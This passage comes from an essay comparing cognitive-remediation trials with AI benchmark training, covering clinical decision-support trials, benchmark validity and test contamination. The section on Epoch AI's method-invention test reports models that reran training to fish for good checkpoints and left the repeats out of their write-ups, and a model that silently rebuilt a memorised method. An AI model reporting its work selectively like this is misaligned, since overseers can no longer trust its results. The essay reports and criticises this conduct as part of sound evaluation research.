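Korom and colleagues conclude that active rollout made the tool significantly more effective, but their intervals support this only weakly. For treatment, the difference between the two periods is about 1.8 times its standard error, which gives a p-value near 0.07. For choosing tests, the effect was slightly smaller after the rollout. Penda also made the tool much faster during the first month, so coaching was not the only change. Still, clinicians clearly began to act on the warnings. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. By the end, the share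 had fallen to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings but was 40% among those who could not.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

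Researchers outside both Penda and OpenAI then led a randomised trial in the same network, with patient outcomes as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic contributing 585 control patients and 90 in the AI group.

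Clinicians with the tool did write better records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a baby with a heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

The trial improved clinicians' decisions without measurably improving patients' health, which looks much like cognitive training that improves memory but doesn't lead to a job. Most people who visit a clinic with a fever or a cough recover whatever the clinician writes down, so there were few failures for better decisions to prevent. Agweyu's team cite a calculation that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

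Experts judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. This trial added no incentives to use the tool. Nobody has tested the coaching in a randomised trial, so we don't know whether it would have made the difference for patients.

### Complementary investment

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a technology with many uses pays off only after firms invest in new processes, skills and ways of organising work. Official statistics count the hours staff spend on this investment as a cost but mostly miss the value of what they build. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the investment starts to raise output.

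Penda fits the first half of this account. It introduced electronic records in 2017 and automatic reminders by 2020, and its first AI assistant had limited uptake. OpenAI calls the difference between what models can do and how people use them in practice the "model-implementation gap". There is less evidence of the later payoff, since the randomised trial did not show that patients were healthier.

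AdLlama and Intercom's model both improved results without anyone reorganising their work, but Meta and Intercom had already built the products, data collection and customer base around an earlier model. The two cases could still fit the theory if most complementary investment comes at the beginning, after which a better model brings gains straight away.

That reading makes the theory hard to refute, because people can blame every disappointment on too little investment and credit every quick success to earlier investment. A proper test would randomly assign the investment. For example, Penda could give every clinic the same tool and coach the staff in a randomly chosen half of them.

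### Matching the elements of remediation

The core elements of cognitive remediation all have rough counterparts in AI.

| Element | Nearest counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Engineers who correct a model's rewards, or Penda's coaches | Penda's coaches taught the clinicians, not the model |
| Practice | Repeated attempts during reinforcement learning | The practice may be the job itself, not an exercise |
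| Strategies | Written instructions for a type of work | Therapists help patients devise their own, while instructions models wrote for themselves did harm |
| Transfer to daily life | Training on responses from real users | The model learns in use, so it has no separate skill to carry over |

The biggest mismatch is where the learning is stored. A patient who learns in rehabilitation to check each instruction takes the habit to the next job. A model with fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts, learns nothing lasting from the documents and people around it, so the benefit disappears if a company deletes the instruction file. But the company can also give the same file to a different model, while a therapist can't transfer one patient's habits to another.

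At Penda, the clinicians may have been the ones who learned. The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, and hardly changed among those who did not. Korom and colleagues take the drop as a sign of growing skill. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that do not trigger warnings, which is partly a skill but also a way to pass the tool's checks.

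### An experiment with four versions of one model

Testing the claim about embedding requires the same four groups as in the clinical case. Researchers would make four versions of one base model: one with narrow training on benchmark-like tasks, one with embedded practice in realistic work, one with both and one with neither. They would give all four the same real jobs, and people who needed the work done would judge the results without knowing which version had produced them. Suppose the success rates came out like this (the numbers are invented).

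| | No embedded practice | Embedded practice |
|---|---|---|
| No narrow training | 30% | 40% |
| Narrow training | 32% | 52% |

Narrow training adds 2 points on its own and 12 points with embedded practice. The interaction is

$$(52 - 40) - (32 - 30) = 10 \text{ points}.$$

If the version with both had scored 42%, narrow training would have added 2 points with or without the embedded practice, and the interaction would be zero. The version with both would still be the best of the four, 12 points ahead of the version with neither, but 10 of those points would have come from the embedded practice. A developer who compared only those two versions would mistake the gain for evidence that the combination works.

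To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction, the researchers would need about 720 separate jobs for each version, or somewhat fewer if all four versions did the same jobs. They would also have to repeat the training several times, since the same training procedure can produce different models. All four versions should get the same total amount of computing, so those without both kinds of training would need some irrelevant practice to make up the difference, much like an active control group.

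Cursor has run an experiment similar to part of this. It gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra training in predicting code, then put all three through identical reinforcement learning. Copies that had become better at predicting code earned more reward afterwards. But the experiment had no copy without reinforcement learning, just as the employment trials had no group without job support. It also measured reward in training rather than performance on real work.

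For equipment, the SkillsBench results allow a rough check. If instructions made a model's ability more useful, the gap between strong and weak models should be larger with instructions than without. Among the 15 models that Li's team ran in OpenHands, each extra point without instructions goes with about 0.9 extra points with them (interval roughly 0.5 to 1.3). A value of 1 would mean that strong and weak models gain equally from instructions. Instructions helped a good deal, but there is no sign that they made ability more useful. The check compares different released models on a benchmark, so it provides little evidence about narrow training.

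### Judging AI by what happens to people

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose to evaluate AI systems by how they change what people can do. They define utility as

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}},$$

where *C* is a set of measures of how well a particular person can reach a particular goal in a particular setting. Evaluators would first list who is affected and what each group wants, then choose measures for each goal, then predict how the system might help or harm, and finally follow people over time.

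Mondal and Bhardwaj's main example is an invented coding assistant that a company might give to 5,000 engineers. It passes 89% of benchmark tasks and closes tickets 32% faster, so it would do well in a standard evaluation. Their fuller evaluation shows a benefit of 0.4 for senior engineers, but a loss of 0.3 for juniors, who learn less, and 0.5 for security review. These numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate the method. Mondal and Bhardwaj also review 28 real cases in which AI systems disappointed, but because all of these are failures, they can't be used to estimate how often benchmark results are misleading.

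The formula needs a comparison group. Suppose a junior programmer can finish 50% of a set of tasks at the start. After six months with an assistant, she finishes 80% with it and 60% without it, so her utility is 30 points with help and 10 without. But if similar programmers who never had the assistant now finish 65% on their own, the assistant has reduced her learning by 5 points. Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend comparing people working alone with people using AI, and they allow a person's unassisted performance on the same date as the baseline. Neither comparison shows the lost 5 points unless some of the people working alone never had the assistant.

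The obvious objection to studying long-term effects is the cost. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users to predict those effects in days, but they concede that a simulator built from a language model may share the faults of the system under test. They would first check simulators against data from real deployments, which is sensible but still requires someone to run the slow studies.

The proposal suits a tool like AI Consult, whose value depends on what clinicians do with it and what they can still do when it is off. It is less suited to an agent that works alone. A company that hands an entire bug to an agent mainly wants to know whether the fix is good, and the fix can be good without changing any engineer's abilities.

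## Where the comparison between drills and benchmark training fails

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the best case for the comparison in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He describes two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will have the better career.

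Sutskever thinks AI models are a more extreme case of the 10,000-hour student. Developers who want a model to be good at competitive programming collect every problem they can find, generate variations, and train the model on them all. He has heard that every company has a team producing new reinforcement learning environments, and he suspects that these teams draw on the benchmarks they want to do well on at release. If models also generalise poorly, this could explain why a model that passes hard tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user complains. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, so his account of other companies' current practice is second-hand.

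The example doesn't show that the extra 9,900 hours were wasted, because the students also differ in talent. Sutskever says the 100-hour student has the "it" factor. Suppose that

$$\text{score} = \text{talent} + 10\log_{10}(\text{hours of practice}),$$

and that both students score 80. Practice accounts for 40 points of one score and 20 of the other, so their talents are 40 and 60. If careers depend on talent, the 100-hour student does better, as Sutskever expects. But another 9,900 hours would raise that student's score to 100 and do no harm to their talent. What the example supports is that a score is weaker evidence of ability when more practice went into it. Finding out what practice itself does requires giving different amounts of it to equally able students, as the drill trials did.

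Those trials found that people who did drills improved at the drills but at little else. This is compatible with another of Sutskever's claims, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", because he is mostly talking about how fast people learn something new. A teenager, for instance, can learn to drive in about ten hours. People can learn new skills that quickly and still gain little from memory exercises.

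A year after the interview, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described a similar mismatch in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and most of the feedback he saw was negative. He wrote that people had thought models no longer had this problem. If earlier models had largely overcome it, it probably comes from how developers trained this one rather than from a fixed limit on what models can learn.

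Patel suggested in reply to Sutskever that if practice at coding competitions doesn't teach a model good judgement about a real codebase, developers can add environments that do, and keep adding them for other kinds of work. He did not defend this approach, and wondered whether a method that learns from one environment and improves at others would be better. But the companies Sutskever describes seem to be relying on a variety of environments.

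Varied practice could help a model in two ways. It might make the model better at tasks unlike any it has practised, and the puzzle and poker experiments provide some support for this. Or it might simply leave fewer tasks unpractised. The second way has no equivalent in patients, which is one of several differences that affect how far the clinical evidence applies to AI.

| Difference | Patients | AI models | Carry-over in AI, compared with patients |
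|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and coverage | Tens of hours on a few exercises | Vast numbers of attempts, sometimes at the job itself | More likely, and less far transfer needed |
| Limits of grading | A therapist can comment on any kind of work | Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt | Less likely where scores are costly or poor |
| General ability | Largely stable during treatment | Often rises from one model to the next | More likely, though not because of the narrow training |
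| Test integrity | Tests usually differ from the exercises | Models may have seen the test items | Less likely |
| Incentives | Therapists want recovery | Developers partly want scores | Less likely |
| Motivation and opportunity | Illness, stigma and benefit rules get in the way | No close counterpart | More likely |
| Outcome | A person's life | The quality of a product | About the same, but less far transfer needed |

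### Practising the job itself

Treatment averaged 32 hours in the 2011 meta-analysis of cognitive remediation. Even the 130 hours planned in Mahncke's trial are far fewer than the 10,000 in Sutskever's example. A developer can run thousands of a model's attempts in parallel. More practice at the same narrow exercise might not transfer any further, but with this capacity a developer can train the model on the job itself as well as on the exercise.

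Let *c* be the share of a user's work that is of a kind the model has practised, *a* its success rate on that work, and *b* its success rate on everything else. Then

$$\text{success in use} = ca + (1-c)b.$$

Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of tasks of the kinds it has practised (*a*) and 30% of other tasks (*b*). If it has practised 40% of the kinds of work a user needs, it will succeed half the time. Doubling the coverage to 80% raises that to 70%. The model becomes much more useful without any transfer, since *b* is still 30%. A clinic can't do this for a patient, because nobody can practise most of the tasks in a working life through computer drills. Supported employment comes closest, by moving the practice into a job.

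But coverage has to include tasks that developers did not have in mind. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In an earlier attempt in February by their colleague Anson Ho, AI failed every task. The tasks differed, so the two results don't measure a rate of progress, but performance on this kind of work is clearly no longer near zero. The newer test had only 11 tasks, and Epoch AI's verdict on whether models could replace its staff was "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

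### Work that is costly or hard to grade

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, whereas a therapist can tell a patient that a phone call to an employer went badly without scoring it. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) uses the term "number-go-up tasks" for problems with a numerical result that anyone can check, and notes that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. A training run can use another model as the judge, but the trained model then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

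Some work does have a reliable score but costs too much to practise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to train a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

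GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also slowed training, and correcting for that cut the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported favourable results, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Picking the best of many runs can make even a useless method look good by luck. If its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half points above the method's true average. Sol's write-up left the repeats out, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

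The comparison holds the models to a harsh standard, because the researchers picked SDPO after it had already succeeded. Most human teams with the same budget might not have matched it either. The misleading write-ups are a problem under any standard, since someone would have to check everything the models reported.

Developers also lose the advantage of vast practice when a task takes this much compute. At 3,000 GPU-hours each, 100,000 attempts, a modest number for short puzzles, would take 300 million GPU-hours. For work like this, a developer has to rely on transfer from tasks that need less compute, and is in a position much closer to that of a therapist with 30 hours.

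Models do better at research when someone else has chosen the problem and the measure of success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. To reach the same score, the best human expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have shown no such acceleration.

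Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar pattern in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Choosing a good question is also hard to train, because it can take years to learn whether a question was worth asking. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experienced researchers' opinions instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers strongly preferred one. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models at long practical tasks,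 did about as well as chance.

Almost every model that Baig and colleagues tested scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on any one score is about ten percentage points either way, so the results are too imprecise to rank the models. They do make it unlikely that any of the models matches the researchers.

The test itself is open to doubt. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could revise their judgements after a discussion, which helped raise agreement among the researchers from 53% to 68%. Also, nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could sometimes be right.

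*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing AI proposals with what researchers later published. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to 2025, and the benchmark measures how closely these match papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI judged that the AI proposals trailed the human papers most in their chance of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models don't seem to have found good ideas that people overlooked.

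This weakness differs from the one Hall and Myers found, which was poor questions despite good designs. The results may differ because the fields differ, or because the studies judged quality differently, since a proposal can be well designed without resembling anything people have published. Either way, models that score high on gradable research tasks have not shown equally good judgement about what to do next.

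### Better models and better training

A patient's general ability changes little during a few months of exercises, and a control group accounts for any change. A new AI model, however, often differs from the last in both pretraining and narrow training. Sutskever says that more pretraining makes a model better at everything "more or less uniformly", and he does not think people have anything like it. Patel suggests childhood or evolution as equivalents. Sutskever sees some resemblance to both, but points out that a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and understands it more deeply.

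If pretraining lifts everything together, models that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on others, and they do. Researchers study this with a method psychologists developed for human test scores. A simple version says that model *i*'s score on benchmark *j* is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where *θ* is an ability that researchers cannot observe directly, *λ* is how much the benchmark depends on it, and *ε* is error. If one such ability accounts for most of the differences between models on many benchmarks, it is a common factor.

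It is tempting to call that factor general intelligence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that in earlier studies it mostly stood for model size. Bigger models do better on nearly everything, and the method had no separate place for size, so size turned up as an ability. Kearns adds one. In simplified form,

$$\theta_i = \beta\log(\text{size}_i) + u_i,$$

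where *β* is how much ability grows with size and *u* is whatever size does not explain. (The full model has several abilities.) He fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of open models. Allowing for its complexity, it fitted better than the older method, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks he had left out more accurately than a rival approach that ignores measurement error.

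A benchmark meant to measure reasoning should reflect an ability that explains scores beyond what an AI model's size already predicts. Researchers can use Kearns's model to test this, which gives them a way to quantify construct validity. The test doesn't show whether that ability matters to a user, because Kearns's model predicts only benchmark scores. It also requires each AI model's size, which leading companies mostly don't disclose.

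Even a perfect correlation between two benchmarks would not show that training on one improves the other. Suppose three models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 40, 50 and 60 in mathematics and 30, 40 and 50 in coding, so each extra point in mathematics goes with an extra point in coding. A developer then drills the smallest model until it scores 50 in mathematics. Based on the pattern, its coding score should rise to 40, but if the drill was narrow, it stays at 30. In this example, greater size raised both scores, and the drill did not change the model's size. People's scores on different cognitive tests are also correlated, yet speed training in the ACTIVE trial had no measurable effect on other speeded tasks.

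This affects how to read the one estimate of slope from real software work. In METR's data, each point gained on the automated tests went with about two-thirds of a point in maintainer acceptance. Let *g* be the share of a benchmark gain that comes from general improvement, and let the two kinds of gain carry over at different rates:

$$\text{observed slope} = g\,s_{\text{general}} + (1-g)\,s_{\text{narrow}}.$$

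If general improvement carries over completely, narrow training carries over at 0.1, and *g* is 0.6, the observed slope is 0.64. The slope would also be 0.64 if both kinds carried over at that rate. The difference may not matter to a buyer choosing between two released models, but it should matter a lot to a developer deciding whether to spend more on benchmark-like tasks, because in the first case the next point gained that way adds a tenth of a point in use.

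### Tests the model may have seen

If Dickinson's team had measured only the practised exercises, their programme would have looked like a success. Clinical trials normally use separate tests, whereas a benchmark's own items may have been in a model's training data.

The method-invention test shows how easily this happens. While Epoch AI was finishing it, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, so its score mostly reflected memory. It searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO", but its write-up never mentioned the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several bad results. None of the models matched the original, including Fable 5 when it was given the paper, so knowing the method wasn't enough to reproduce it.

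Scores can also be unreliable even if no test questions have leaked. Kearns cites studies in which rewording questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, changed results drastically. Flaws in benchmarks are common. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch AI had recently reviewed, one passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge.

Even with a new test, people can disagree about the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, and every leading model scored below 1% when the test was released. According to Buntz (2026), in *Research & Development World*, GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard software, but 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. A psychologist would not compare the memory score of a patient who took notes during the test with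 the scores of patients who did not. But a user who has the same software gets its benefit, so 99.9% may be more useful to that user and 62.7% fairer for comparing companies.

These problems make a benchmark gain less likely to carry over to real work than the same gain on a clinical test, but they do not make the model worse at that work. If a developer removes leaked items from a benchmark, the model's score will fall while its performance in use stays the same.

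### What therapists and developers are trying to achieve

A therapist has little reason to want a patient to score well on a word list for its own sake. People who build and study treatments have more mixed incentives, since some sell the exercises and many trials use cognitive tests as their main outcome. But patients don't choose therapists from a public ranking of memory scores, whereas AI companies advertise their models by benchmark results. Patel joked that the real reward hackers are the researchers who focus too much on evaluations. Kearns cites evidence that companies' selective reporting has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of models.

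But developers also have a commercial reason to fix faults, at least those that users notice. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the company had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with, and said it would prioritize this. Users are much less likely to notice code that will be hard to maintain in a year.

Attention to scores can be useful too. frmsaul wants more benchmarks for AI safety research because companies work hard to raise any number they can measure, and some data suppliers already sell AI research tasks for this purpose. This directs effort well if the benchmark covers most of the work, but if it covers only the part that is easy to score, the same effort will widen the gap between scores and performance at the work itself. Incentives therefore make carry-over less likely on average, and how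 much less depends on the quality of the test.

### Illness, employers and benefits

A patient whose memory has improved may still be out of work for other reasons. Schizophrenia can reduce motivation, employers turn people down because of their psychiatric history, and taking a job may put someone's disability benefits at risk. These barriers don't apply to a model, which attempts whatever task it gets, even after many rejections.

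Weak effects on patients' employment are therefore a poor guide to what a model's improved skill would achieve. A trial will show no employment benefit if a drill improves patients' job skills but nobody hires them, whereas users get better bug fixes immediately if narrow training improves a model's ability to make them.

These barriers explain only part of the clinical result. Stigma and benefit rules do not affect how patients perform in a role-play at a clinic, yet neither Dickinson's nor Mahncke's patients improved at role-plays. In the trial that removed the computer exercises from a combined programme, everyone had help finding work, and the exercises still made no detectable difference. Some of the failure must come from how little the drills taught, and this is the part that could also apply to AI models.

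AI systems also face external obstacles. A company may refuse an agent access to its private files, or staff may ignore good advice, as clinicians at Penda often did. A better model will then add little until someone removes the obstacle. But a company can grant access in an afternoon, while employers' attitudes change much more slowly.

### A life and a product

Rehabilitation succeeds if it improves a person's life, including their work, their friendships and how they feel about both. In the same trial, the patients who did computer exercises became more satisfied with their finances without earning more. That satisfaction is a real benefit to the patients, but a benchmark gain that only pleases the developer doesn't help users.

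A person also has to handle all the different tasks in a day, whereas a product can be useful for just one. A company can use one model for code and another for customer service, and replace either next month. Narrow improvement is therefore worth much more, and the lack of far transfer matters less. People who use one general assistant for all their work lose most of that advantage, because they need it to be good at whatever comes up.

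Developers can also build several versions of a product and release the best, which nobody can do with a patient. If they choose by benchmark score, they choose partly for luck, so the winner's score tends to be too high. For the same reason, the best of Fable 5's repeated runs made its method look better than it was. Retesting the winner on new tasks before announcing its score would remove that error.
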